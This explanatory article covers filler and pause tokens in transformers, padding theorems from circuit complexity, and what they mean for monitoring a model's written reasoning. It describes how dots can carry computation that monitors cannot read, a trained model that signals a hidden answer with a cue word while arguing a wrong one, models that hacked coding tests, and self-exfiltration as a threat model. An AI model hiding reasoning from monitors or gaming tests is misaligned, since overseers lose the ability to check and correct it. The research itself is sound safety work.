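# Extra tokens and hidden computation in language models

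## How extra tokens give a transformer more room to compute

A large language model writes its output in small pieces called tokens, and it does about the same amount of arithmetic for each one, whether the token is the answer to a problem or a full stop. Models tend to do better on hard problems when they write out intermediate steps before the answer, which researchers call chain of thought. The obvious explanation is that the steps contain useful information. The steps also add tokens, and each added token lets a transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all current language models, do more computation before it answers. A row of dots between the question and the answer, which researchers call filler tokens, provides some of that extra computation too, even though the dots have no content.

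Filler tokens, such as rows of dots, are a practical problem for AI safety because AI companies check for misbehaviour by reading their models' written reasoning, and the dots don't show what a model is computing. How serious the problem is depends on what kinds of computation the dots make possible.

### What happens when a transformer answers

A user might ask a language model, "What is the greatest common divisor of 128 and 352?" The answer is 32, the largest whole number that divides both. Software first splits the question into tokens, which can be whole words, word fragments or single characters (Quanta Magazine, 2025). Each token occupies one position in the sequence, and the model turns it into an embedding, a long list of numbers. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. One run from the bottom of the stack to the top is called a forward pass.

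*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes computation through a transformer's layers in terms that many researchers now use. Each position has a vector, called the residual stream, that starts as the embedding. Each layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back, so after any layer the vector is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Its value at a given layer is that position's hidden state at that layer.

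Each layer has an MLP, which processes each position separately, and attention, which moves information between positions. Attention compares a query computed at each position with a key from every position it can read, and closer matches get larger weights. Position i then receives the weighted sum r<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> A<sub>ij</sub>v<sub>j</sub>, where v<sub>j</sub> is the "value" vector at position j and A<sub>ij</sub> is the weight on position j for position i.

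In these models, a position can read only itself and earlier positions. Filler dots placed before the question therefore cannot help with it, because no information about the question reaches them. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) found that, in large models with downloadable weights, filler between the question and the answer raised accuracy, while filler before the question did not. Because positions cannot read later ones, new tokens also never change old hidden states, so the software can store each position's keys and values in a KV cache instead of recomputing them.

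After the last layer, the model converts the final hidden state at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling step picks one. That token is added to the end of the sequence, and its embedding enters the first layer to begin the next forward pass. *State over Tokens* (2025) describes the token sequence as the only carrier of information from one pass to the next. This holds even with a KV cache, because the cache stores only what the model could recompute from the tokens.

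### One question, three ways of answering

Suppose the model has 60 layers and the question is 20 tokens long. Reading the question takes 1,200 layer evaluations, where one evaluation means running one layer at one position. The model might then answer immediately, after 100 dots, or after 100 tokens of written working.

| Way of answering | Layer evaluations added | Longest chain from question to answer |
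|---|---|---|
| At once | 0 | 60 layers |
| After 100 dots | 6,000 | 60 layers |
| After 100 written tokens | 6,000 | about 6,000 layers |

The dots add five times the computation used to read the question, but they don't increase the number of steps that can be done in sequence. Attention at each layer uses what the layer below produced at earlier positions, so each step that depends on a previous one must happen at a higher layer, and a model with 60 layers can do at most 60 such steps. Suppose the hidden state at some dot first contains a useful result at layer 40. Later positions can use it from layer 41 onwards, but not at layer 10, so only 20 layers remain to build on it.

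A hundred written tokens take the same 6,000 layer evaluations, but these can run in sequence. The model produces the first token after 60 layers and takes it back as input, so all 60 layers can use it to produce the second. This allows a chain of 6,000 layers, plus 60 more for the pass that produces the answer.

*LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, a 2023 post by Sachan written at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes the transformer as a circuit. Extra tokens such as dots make the circuit wider, so it can do more computation in parallel. Its serial depth, the number of steps that must follow one another, is still capped at the number of layers.

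The same post used greatest common divisors to show how width helps. Euclid's method, the usual one, is a chain of divisions. Dividing 352 by 128 leaves 96, dividing 128 by 96 leaves 32, and dividing 96 by 32 leaves 0, so the answer is 32. No division can start until the previous one has finished. With enough dots, a model could use a much cruder method. An early layer assigns a candidate divisor to each dot, a middle layer tests every candidate at once, and a later layer picks the largest one that divides both numbers. A hundred dots cover the candidates from 1 to 100, including 32.

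The method is wasteful because, as the numbers get longer, the list of candidates grows far faster than the number of steps in Euclid's algorithm. A hundred dots don't help when the divisor is 5,000. There is also no evidence that models use this method, and GPT-4's results on this task were noisy, with no obvious trend. Still, the method shows that a problem people solve in sequence can sometimes also be solved in parallel.

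Counting a layer as one step is crude, because each layer is itself a short chain of operations. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) counts these operations one by one. The contrast between dots and written tokens still holds under this finer count, but it depends on the network running each layer once per pass. Some newer designs run the same block of layers several times within one forward pass. Under the measure in Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth*, their depth is the depth of the block times the number of times it runs.

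### How little a token holds

Written tokens add that depth, but each one carries far less information than a hidden state can hold. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) lists the dimensions of DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model with a vocabulary of 129,280 tokens and hidden states of 7,168 numbers each. A choice among 129,280 options carries at most log₂(129,280) bits, which is just under 17. At 16 bits per number, a hidden state rounded down to 7,000 numbers has space for 112,000 bits, more than 6,000 times as much. Even 100 written tokens together carry at most 1,700 bits. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from 2026, has the same hidden-state size and the same 61 layers, according to the reference page *DeepSeek V4*.

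*The Weight of Silence* (2026) describes the information lost in sampling. A hidden state may represent several plausible next steps, or ambiguity about which is right, but sampling reduces this to one word, and the next pass starts from that word. Some researchers have built models that skip sampling and feed the hidden state straight back in, which removes both the bottleneck and the readable text.

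The 112,000 figure measures storage, most of which a model may be unable to use. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) gives the capacity of m vectors as m · d<sub>eff</sub> · log₂B, where d<sub>eff</sub> is the number of useful coordinates and B is the number of values that the reader can tell apart in each. Either could be well below what the hardware allows. Text also holds less in practice than its nominal capacity. In the memory benchmark of *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026), the most compact plain-language notes that the model could still decode reliably took about 20 tokens per item, which have a nominal capacity of about 340 bits.

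Many problems need no more than 17 bits. The remainders in Euclid's method are 96, 32 and 0, and any number below 512 fits in nine bits. Where each channel leads matters more than how much it carries. Hidden states carry a lot of information, but only upwards through the layers. Information can return to the bottom layer only through sampled tokens, which carry very little.

### What a token can be for

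When a model writes "352 = 2 × 128 + 96" and later divides 128 by 96, it makes semantic use of the token "96", meaning that a later step reads the token's content. If the token were 95 instead, the rest of the working would go wrong. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) compares such tokens to the variables in a program, which hold intermediate results. In its experiments, the model kept most of its ability to solve the problems when each intermediate number was stored in a single non-text token instead of a string of digits, so the wording hardly mattered as long as the value was stored.

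The 32nd dot in the trial-division scheme is an example of computational use. It helps only because its position gives the network somewhere to test whether 32 divides both 128 and 352. The dot itself contains no information about either number. In principle any other token would work, because each token adds a fixed amount of capacity regardless of its content, as *State over Tokens* notes.

A written step can help through its content, through the extra room it gives the model to compute, or through both. These effects are hard to separate in practice, because "96" is also a position with 60 layers above it. Better accuracy with filler tokens does not prove that the extra room helped, either. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) point out in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* that inserting tokens also shifts positions and attention patterns, and that filler may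 act as a cue about how to respond. They do not attribute the gains they measured to extra computation alone.

In encoded use, a token carries information that later steps rely on but a human reader would not recover. For example, a model might open its working with "Certainly" when both numbers in a problem are even and "Sure" when they are not, and then rely on the difference. Something close to this happened when Baherwani and colleagues trained a model by rewarding reasoning that led it to the right answer while misleading another model that read the same text. The model learned to state the correct answer early, write a word such as "wait", and then argue for a wrong conclusion. It used the cue word as a signal to give the earlier answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports no evidence that GPT-6 Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text.

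A monitor, meaning a person or a second model that reads an AI's text to judge what it is doing, can read the reasoning in semantic use. In encoded use, the choice of words varies with the hidden content, so somebody might work out the pattern. In computational use, the dots look the same whether the model is finding a divisor or working out how to sabotage a test. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, observed that the most common methods for making models behave well all depend on judging output tokens, and these methods can't evaluate reasoning carried out across dots. Someone with access to the network and a way to decode its hidden states could still examine those.

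Experimenters usually insert the dots themselves, which they call prefilling, rather than having the model generate them. They use the same sequence for every question, so the filler cannot carry any information about a particular problem. The network can also process prefilled positions in parallel, which may be more efficient than generating tokens one after another, and Baherwani and colleagues expect that efficiency to tempt developers.

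A model can also write filler itself. Brauer and colleagues gave Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, some examples and told it not to reason in words, and it produced filler in 71% of attempts. Writing a hundred dots takes a hundred passes, but if every token has to be a dot, the dots can't carry information about the question back to the first layer, so the longest chain of computation is still 60 layers. If the model can choose how many dots to write, or whether to write dots or letters, its choice can depend on what it has computed so far. The filler then encodes a little information, and the chain can be longer than 60 layers. Self-written filler also makes the measurements harder to interpret, because the attempts in which a model complies may not be typical of the rest.

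### Why developers read the reasoning

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), by some forty researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, argues for relying on written reasoning. It gives two reasons to expect that a monitor would catch misbehavior. The first is propensity, meaning that models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to, and misbehaving models have written things like "Let's hack" in theirs. The paper considers this useful but not robust, since later models might stop doing it.

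The other reason is necessity, which follows from the model's limited number of layers. Text is the only route from the later layers back to the earlier ones, so a long enough chain of dependent steps has to pass through it. If the worst things an AI could do, such as copying itself out of a company's servers undetected, require long planning, then some of that planning must appear as tokens. By default, people should be able to read those tokens, because models learn to use words from human writing. Korbak and colleagues acknowledged that a model could come to use words with meanings of its own, that the visible part of its reasoning could be the harmless part, and that some dangerous acts may not need much thought.

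Developers still rely heavily on monitoring a model's written reasoning. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes using it to catch models that subverted coding tests or deceived users, and calls it one of the few tools that may work on superhuman systems. OpenAI's later *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) concludes that reading the reasoning can be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, calls this monitoring OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking whether alignment training has worked. Pachocki argues that a model has no direct incentive to hide anything in its reasoning if training rewards only the outcome.

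Filler tokens weaken the argument from necessity but don't refute it. Dots don't raise the 60-layer limit, so a task that needs a longer chain of steps still needs text. But they let a model do more computation within that limit, and Korbak and colleagues had already warned that as models do more complex reasoning in their activations, fewer tasks will require them to write it out. By September 2026, Pachocki was reporting that OpenAI's ability to rely on its bet was "progressively diminishing", in part because its models had become much smarter even when they wrote no reasoning.

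## What theory proves about blank tokens

Dots don't let a transformer do more steps in sequence than it has layers, but the number of layers alone doesn't tell us how much the extra positions help within that limit. Complexity theorists have answered this question exactly for an idealised transformer by comparing it with the Boolean circuit, a much older model of parallel computation. They call the dots padding, meaning identical blank symbols appended to the input before the model runs.

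### Circuits of fixed depth

A Boolean circuit takes in bits, passes them through logic gates and outputs a single bit. A gate can feed only later gates. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Gates at the same level can work at the same time, so depth is roughly how long the circuit takes when hardware is unlimited.

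A circuit handles inputs of only one length, so theorists study families of circuits, one for each input length n, and ask how size and depth grow with n. In the class AC0, depth stays within a fixed limit, size grows no faster than some polynomial such as n² or n⁵, and the gates are AND, OR and NOT, with any number of inputs to an AND or an OR. TC0 has the same limits on size and depth but adds threshold gates, which output 1 when at least a set number of their inputs are 1.

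Parity, the problem of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s, shows what counting adds. For five bits, a threshold circuit can use five gates that each read the whole string. They test whether the number of 1s is at least 1, fewer than 2, at least 3, fewer than 4, and at least 5. A string with an odd number of 1s passes exactly three of these tests, and one with an even number passes exactly two. A sixth gate gives the answer by checking whether the string passed more than two tests. For example, 10110 has three 1s, so it passes the first, third and fourth tests, and the sixth gate identifies the number of 1s as odd.

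The same design works for n bits with n + 1 gates and a depth of two. Furst, Saxe and Sipser proved in 1984 that no design of fixed depth and polynomial size works without threshold gates, so AC0 is strictly smaller than TC0. TC0 also includes multiplication and division of long numbers.

### Why padding never leaves TC0

A 2023 theorem places ordinary transformers inside TC0, and the proof goes through the network layer by layer. The MLP at one position does a fixed amount of arithmetic on short numbers, so a small, fixed-depth circuit can compute it. Attention is harder because each position has to add up contributions from all n positions. AND and OR gates can't do that in fixed depth, but threshold gates can. A whole layer needs one copy of these circuits per position, and the copies run in parallel, so they multiply the size by n without adding depth. Stacking 60 layers multiplies the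 depth by 60, which is still a constant because the number of layers doesn't depend on the length of the prompt.

Pfau and colleagues extended the argument to blank tokens, which change only the number of positions. Suppose a model reading m tokens corresponds to a circuit with at most m³ gates. If a prompt of n tokens is followed by n² blanks, the model reads n + n² tokens, which is at most 2n², so the circuit has at most 8n⁶ gates. That is far more than before, but it is still polynomial in n, and the depth hasn't changed. The same holds for any polynomial number of blanks, because a polynomial of a polynomial is a polynomial.

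The argument fails if the number of blanks is exponential. Trial division needs exponentially many, because a number with n digits has up to 10<sup>n</sup> candidate divisors, so the method doesn't show that padded transformers can find greatest common divisors in general.

### Six dots for four tuples

Padding may still help with problems inside TC0. Pfau and colleagues use the 3SUM problem to show how. In their example input, "A05 B75 C22 D13", each letter labels a pair of digits. The task is to decide whether any three of the four pairs sum to zero modulo 10, digit by digit. B, C and D do, because the first digits add up to 10 (7 + 2 + 1), as do the second digits (5 + 2 + 3), and 10 counts as 0.

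A model can sum every pair of tuples and then look for a third tuple that completes each sum, which takes less work than checking every group of three. Four tuples make six pairs, so six dots are enough, one for each pair.

| Pair at this dot | Sum modulo 10 | Third tuple needed | In the input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 70 | 30 | No |
| A and C | 27 | 83 | No |
| A and D | 18 | 92 | No |
| B and C | 97 | 13 | Yes, D |
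| B and D | 88 | 22 | Yes, C |
| C and D | 35 | 75 | Yes, B |

In one layer, each dot attends to its two tuples and adds them, which fills in the second column for all six pairs at once. In the next layer, each dot attends to the input again to look for a third tuple that completes a solution, excluding the two already used. The last three dots all find a match because their pairs come from the same solution, each with a different tuple left out. In a third layer, the position that produces the answer attends to the dots and checks whether any of them found a match.

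Three rounds of attention are enough for any number of tuples, and only the number of dots grows. A hundred tuples make 4,950 pairs, compared with 161,700 groups of three. The method suits dots because no dot depends on another dot's result from the same layer.

It is less clear that a model needs the dots. Pfau and colleagues give a heuristic argument that it does: the number of groups grows as n³, while one layer of attention links only n² pairs of positions, so for large n the problem should be too big for a model without filler. A calculation along the lines of earlier work by Sanford and colleagues would allow even a small model, with 10 million parameters, to handle 3SUM on up to 10,000 tuples without filler. Pfau and colleagues consider that bound unrealistically loose, and they base their case that filler matters here on models they trained.

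### One blank for every assignment

Pfau and colleagues suspected that the trick generalises, but in 2024 nobody knew whether padded transformers could solve every problem in TC0, or even in AC0. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* that transformers of fixed depth, given a polynomial number of blanks, can solve exactly the problems in TC0.

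Their proof uses logical formulas. A first-order formula about a string has variables that stand for positions, and basic statements such as "the token at position p is D" or "p comes before q". It combines these using "and", "or", "not", and the quantifiers "for some p" and "for every p". For example, 3SUM can be written as this formula: for some p, some q and some r, all different, the tuples at p, q and r sum to zero. Merrill and Sabharwal also allow a majority quantifier, which holds when most pairs of positions (p, q) satisfy the statement that follows it. By a 1990 theorem, formulas of this kind define exactly the problems in TC0, so a transformer design that can evaluate all of them can solve every problem in TC0.

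A formula with k variables, on an input of n tokens, has n<sup>k</sup> possible assignments of positions to variables. The construction uses one blank for each assignment, so 3SUM on four tuples uses 4³ = 64 blanks. The model computes each blank's assignment from the blank's number. For example, 27 is 123 in base 4, and if A counts as 0, those digits pick out B, C and D. Attention then fetches these three tuples, and the MLP checks whether they sum to zero, which they do, so blank 27 stores "true".

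Attention also evaluates the quantifiers. For "some r", each blank averages the stored values over the n blanks that share its p and q. When p is B and q is C, only D works as r, so the average is 1/4. Any average above 1/(2n), here 1/8, means at least one r works. For "every r", the average must exceed (2n − 1)/(2n), here 7/8. For the majority quantifier, the blank averages over all n² pairs and compares the result with 1/2. The blanks then evaluate the quantifier over q in the same way, and finally the one over p, after which every blank holds the answer.

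Each level of nesting in the formula takes one layer, so a formula of nesting depth l takes l layers, however long the input is. These blanks have to attend to blanks on both sides, but in ordinary language models a position cannot attend to later ones. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this by giving each layer its own copy of the whole sequence, placed after the previous copy. This multiplies the number of blanks by the number of layers but adds no layers.

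This general method uses 64 blanks where the pair-sum method used six. On a prompt of 1,000 tokens, a formula with two variables needs a million blanks, and one with three variables needs a billion. Cleverer methods may need far fewer, and the minimum is unknown for most problems. But the theorem alone is no reason to expect a hundred dots after a prompt of that length to do much.

### One blank for every gate

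London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, reach TC0 more directly by laying out a circuit along the sequence. Each gate and each wire gets a blank, which they call a pause token. The position codes, vectors that mark each token's place in the sequence, contain the wiring diagram. One transformer layer copies values onto the wires. The next layer adds up the values arriving at each gate, and the MLP applies the threshold. The parity circuit for five bits has six gates and 30 wires, so it would take 36 pause tokens and four layers. For 100 bits, it would take 10,201 pause tokens and still four layers.

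The circuits a padded transformer can simulate depend on its numeric precision, the number of bits it uses for each number. London and Kanade prove that padded transformers match AC0 with constant precision and TC0 with precision that grows as the logarithm of n. In their arithmetic, any sum above the largest available number is capped at that number. An OR gate still works under this cap because its output depends only on whether the sum is above zero, but a threshold gate that must distinguish 500 from 501 fails if both are capped to the same value. Logarithmic precision is enough for threshold gates because counting to n takes only about log₂ n bits, or ten bits to count to 1,000.

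Real models use the same number format for every prompt, so strictly speaking their precision is constant. But a 16-bit format can distinguish 65,536 values, which is enough for a prompt of a few thousand tokens. London and Kanade couldn't test the constant-precision case realistically because it required either inputs too long for their available compute or rounding so coarse that training became unstable. At ordinary prompt lengths, TC0 probably describes real models better than AC0 does. Compressing a model's stored weights doesn't change this, as long as its thresholds stay exact, but also compressing its activations to constant precision reduces it to AC0.

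Results about unpadded transformers often depend on other choices theorists make when defining the model. Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, worked out which of these choices still matter with polynomial padding. They define a model's volume as the width of its hidden state times the bits per number. The volume must grow at least as fast as log n, because a position needs that many bits to tell n positions apart. Above this minimum, neither the type of attention, nor extra width, nor precision beyond logarithmic changes what a padded model can solve.

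What a model can compute depends on its depth and on whether its precision grows with the input at all. Higher precision can make up for a narrower hidden state, but a constant-precision model stays in AC0 even if its hidden state is polynomially wide. Telling a million positions apart takes only 20 bits, a tiny fraction of the space in a real model's hidden state.

### Which gaps anyone has proved

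These results establish exactly which problems padded models can solve. They don't show that padding helps, because a model without blanks might already solve all of them.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Some problems in TC0 lie outside AC0 | Proved |
| Blanks add power at constant precision, if each input length can have its own model | Proved |
| Blanks add power at constant precision, if one simple procedure builds all the models | Proved for fixed depth, with more than polynomially many blanks |
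| Blanks add power at logarithmic precision | Conjectured |
| At constant precision, extra layers can do things that blanks can't | Proved |
| Some problems in P lie outside TC0 | Conjectured |

London and Kanade prove the second claim by comparing circuit sizes. A constant-precision transformer without blanks corresponds to a circuit with at most about n<sup>K</sup> gates, for some fixed K. But for every K, AC0 contains a problem that needs more than n<sup>K</sup> gates. A model with enough blanks can solve such a problem even though a model without them can't.

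The size theorem behind this proof has no counterpart for families built by a single procedure. London and Kanade's substitute compares models of the same fixed depth and needs a quasi-polynomial number of blanks, or 2 to the power (log n)<sup>c</sup> for an input of n tokens and some constant c. If c is 2, an input of 1,024 tokens would get 2<sup>100</sup> blanks.

The "strictly increase" in London and Kanade's title is not proved at logarithmic precision, the more realistic case, because known lower bounds for threshold circuits are too weak. When they wrote, the best general lower bounds for TC0 showed only that some problems need slightly more than n wires, while the circuit for a single attention layer already has about n². So nobody could prove that any particular TC0 problem was too big for a transformer without blanks. Svete and colleagues conjecture that such problems exist for models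 with the minimum volume, unless the size hierarchies of these circuit classes collapse. They leave open how far much greater width or precision could replace padding.

The claim about layers has stronger support. London and Kanade show that, however many layers a constant-precision model has, some deeper constant-precision model with blanks can solve a problem that the shallower one cannot solve with any polynomial number of blanks. Their proof uses Håstad's 1986 result that AC0 circuits can solve more problems with each added level.

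The table's last row matters for any comparison between dots and written reasoning. P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Theorists expect some of these to lie outside TC0, such as deciding whether a path connects two points in a network, or finding the result of a long series of shuffles. Pfau and colleagues state as fact that transformers can't solve such problems without written steps, but this depends on the conjecture that the problems lie outside TC0. If TC0 turned out to equal P, a polynomial number of blanks would be enough for every problem in P.

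Conjectures in this field sometimes fail. The exponential time hypothesis, from 1999, was that solving 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, takes exponential time. Researchers derived many other results from it. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes how OpenAI proved the hypothesis false in October 2026. The derived results may still be true, but the hypothesis no longer supports them.

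No one has yet proved that TC0 differs from P. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), which catalogues the company's theoretical results as of October 7, lists no separation of TC0 from a larger class. A proof of VP ≠ VNP followed in November. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that this proof is about circuits that add and multiply to build polynomials. It leaves the TC0 question open. On November 25, Aaronson wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that a proof of P ≠ NP is "not far". NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. A proof of P ≠ NP would put the hardest of these problems outside TC0, but it wouldn't show that TC0 differs from P.

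### What the theorems assume

Merrill and Sabharwal's transformer uses averaging hard attention, in which each position gives all its weight to the best-matching positions, split evenly if there is a tie. Real transformers use softmax attention, which gives every readable position some weight. Suppose the right position scores 10 points higher than each of the others. It gets about 96% of the weight when there are 1,000 others, but only about 18% when there are 100,000, so the result is mostly noise from the other positions. Softmax can therefore imitate hard attention only up to a given length.

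Svete and colleagues show that softmax attention can match hard attention exactly at logarithmic precision if it gets sharper as inputs get longer. Their proof sets the sharpness according to the input length, and they don't know whether a single fixed model could achieve the same match.

The proofs differ in uniformity, which is how closely the models for different input lengths must be related. Without any rule connecting them, a family of models could "solve" problems that no computer can, by having the right answer for each length built in. Merrill and Sabharwal use the strictest rule, with the same parameters for every length. London and Kanade allow a different model for each length, provided that a program with very little memory can write them all down. This looser rule lets the position codes contain the plan of a whole circuit. In a real prompt, the dots' position codes encode only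 their positions, so the model's trained weights would have to supply the plan.

The arithmetic is idealised too. London and Kanade, like Svete and colleagues, use fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of digits on each side of the point, and rely on rounding to turn small differences into clean yes-or-no decisions. Real models mostly use floating-point numbers, and Svete and colleagues warn that their results, especially the upper bounds, may not carry over. Such details can change which problems a model can solve. If sums that are too large wrapped round to the start of the range instead of stopping at the maximum, constant-precision models could solve problems outside AC0.

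The most easily overlooked assumption is that inputs grow without limit while depth stays fixed. A real model has a maximum prompt length, and 60 layers is a lot compared with the logarithm of that length. To find a path through a network, for example, a model could first find all connections of up to two steps, then four, then eight, and reach 1,024 steps after ten rounds. No fixed number of layers is enough for networks of every size, but 60 might be enough for every network that fits in the prompt, given enough blanks. The fact that a problem is outside TC0 is therefore weak evidence that a particular model can't solve it at a particular size.

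### Why "expressible" does not mean "learned"

Each of these constructions shows that suitable weights exist. Training has to find them by starting from random values and making many small adjustments, and London and Kanade say they have no theoretical result on whether it can.

Their parity experiment suggests that it is difficult. They trained three versions of a two-layer GPT-2-style model on strings of 20 to 300 bits: an ordinary model that answered at once, a model that also answered at once but whose positions could read later positions as well as earlier ones, and an ordinary model with one pause token for each bit of input. When the only feedback was whether the final answer was right, none of them beat chance at any length.

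London and Kanade then added hints, which are training targets for the intermediate positions. The pause tokens learned to predict whether the string contained at least one 1, at least two, and so on up to n, which is essentially the first level of the parity circuit. The model that could read in both directions had the same targets. In the ordinary model, only the last position can attend to the whole string, so the target at each bit was instead the parity of the string so far.

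With hints, the ordinary model's accuracy fell to chance by the time strings reached 100 bits. The model that could read in both directions stayed nearly perfect up to about 200 bits, and the one with pause tokens did better still. London and Kanade infer that pause tokens help partly because they come after the question, so each one can read all of it. They think the rest of the gain comes from having separate positions to store partial results.

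The ordinary model's hint was a chain of running totals, which is awkward to learn with two layers, so some of the gap may come from the hints rather than the extra positions. No theorem discussed here rules out parity for a log-precision model without blanks. The experiment is evidence about what models learn in training, and it rests on three runs per setting.

Pfau and colleagues give two reasons why filler is hard to learn. First, training on text normally corrects a model at every token, but the text can't show what a dot should compute. Second, the reasoning that people write down is mostly serial. A person solving 3SUM might add the first digits of A, B and C, and go on to the second digits only if the first sum is zero. Dots are poorly suited to that procedure because the model processes them in parallel. The model would have to discover the all-pairs method from examples that never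 use it, and in Pfau and colleagues' training runs it generally didn't.

London and Kanade conclude that the risk of models using pause tokens to hide their reasoning is limited. They argue that the tokens help only with parallel problems, and that training data mostly shows sequential steps. The first argument depends on the conjecture that TC0 is smaller than P, and even if that is true, TC0 includes a good deal of arithmetic. The second applies best to models that learn from human text. Developers also train reasoning models by rewarding correct answers, so a model could find a parallel method that nobody has written down. In the parity experiment, however, models learned nothing from feedback on the answer alone.

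## Why written tokens can do more than blank ones

A transformer of fixed depth cannot solve problems outside TC0, even with a polynomial number of blank tokens. It probably can with tokens it writes itself, because each one carries a result from the last layer back to the first. The range of problems it can solve depends on how many tokens it writes.

### What each number of written steps allows

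In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) showed that a transformer can run any Boolean circuit by writing down the output of one gate at a time. For example, a circuit might compute NOT of its first input and then the AND of that result with its second input. The position codes specify which gate to compute at each step and which values feed it. Attention fetches those values, the MLP applies the gate, and the model writes the result. If the inputs are 0 and 1, the model writes 1 for the NOT gate and then 1 for the AND gate.

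A model can compute a circuit with T gates by writing T tokens, one for each gate, however deep the circuit is. Each value the model writes goes back in at the first layer, which in Li and colleagues' terms resets that value's depth to zero. London and Kanade's pause tokens also provide a place to compute each gate, but the whole depth of the circuit has to fit within the network's layers.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how a transformer can simulate a Turing machine. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a step-by-step computer, and it moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. The transformer writes one token for each step of the machine. To find the symbol under the machine's head, the transformer uses attention to look up what the machine last wrote there.

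In this way, a transformer can imitate t steps of a Turing machine by writing t tokens. A Turing machine needs about t² steps to imitate a transformer that writes t tokens, as long as t is at least the length of the input. Squaring a polynomial gives another polynomial, so a model that writes a polynomial number of tokens can solve exactly the problems in P. This result assumes that the number of tokens is limited in advance. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that a model that keeps writing until it produces a stop symbol can imitate any Turing machine for as long as the machine runs.

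| Written tokens, for an input of n tokens | What the model can solve | When this beats blanks |
|---|---|---|
| About log n | Nothing outside TC0 | Never |
| About n | Every regular language | If TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| About n² | Whether a path connects two points in a network of one-way links | If TC0 ≠ NL |
| Any polynomial | Every problem in P | If TC0 ≠ P |

A regular language is a pattern, such as "an odd number of 1s", that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise in one reading. NC1 is the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve when their gates have at most two inputs and their depth grows as log n. NC1 lies inside NL, whose hardest problems include the path problem, and NL lies inside P. A proof that TC0 ≠ NC1 would therefore also settle the other two conjectures.

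Very short chains add no computational power because a circuit can try all of them at once. If the model writes ten tokens and has two symbols to choose from, there are 1,024 possible chains. A circuit can contain one copy of the network's computation for each chain, find the chain the model would have written, and use its answer. A chain of log₂ n tokens takes n copies, which is still polynomial. Li and colleagues proved this for fixed-point arithmetic. Merrill and Sabharwal had a looser bound for short chains, but they couldn't name a problem that so few steps would help solve.

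At constant precision, the advantage of written tokens can be proved without relying on a conjecture. A model with only blank tokens stays in AC0 and so can't compute parity, but with n written tokens it can do so by writing down the running parity.

Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, 2026) proved, also without relying on a conjecture, that longer chains solve more problems than shorter ones. Going from n² steps to n<sup>2.02</sup> is enough, as is a similarly small increase from any reasonable budget of at least n steps. For blanks at logarithmic precision, it is still only a conjecture that some are better than none.

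Merrill and Sabharwal describe padding as a chain of thought in which every token must be the same blank symbol. The hierarchy theorem then implies that for any fixed polynomial number of blanks, some problem can be solved with a longer written chain but not with that many blanks. More blanks might be enough to solve that problem, and only the conjectures in the table rule this out.

Such conjectures are hard to prove because a proof has to exclude every possible method. Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that proving P ≠ NP would mean showing that every possible set of neural network weights fails, along with every other efficient algorithm. Fortnow expects no proof soon. Aaronson is more hopeful after seeing OpenAI prove that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. That result includes a lower bound, which Aaronson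 had not expected to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP. Neither discusses TC0 and NC1, but separating those classes would also require proving a lower bound.

### A long list of shuffles

Put five objects, A to E, in a row and apply a list of shuffles, which mathematicians call permutations. The shuffle 23451 moves the object in place 2 to place 1, the one in place 3 to place 2, and so on, and the object in place 1 goes to the end. The problem is to find the final order. A model that writes its working can use one token per shuffle:

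| Shuffle | Order the model writes |
|---|---|
| 21345 | BACDE |
| 23451 | ACDEB |
| 15342 | ABDEC |
| 32145 | DBAEC |

Each line depends only on the line above it and one shuffle, so the work per token never grows. Five objects have 120 possible orders, so a vocabulary of 120 symbols is enough for a list of any length.

With blanks, the model can't feed an order back into the first layer, but it can merge neighbouring shuffles. Doing 21345 and then 23451 has the same effect as the single shuffle 13452, and doing 15342 and then 32145 is the same as doing 35142. One layer can do both merges, because neither depends on the other. A later layer merges the two results into 42153, which turns ABCDE into DBAEC, as in the table.

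Four shuffles therefore take two rounds. A list of 1,024 shrinks to 512, then 256, and reaches a single shuffle after ten rounds. Each doubling of the list adds a round, so a network with a fixed number of layers will have too few for a long enough list.

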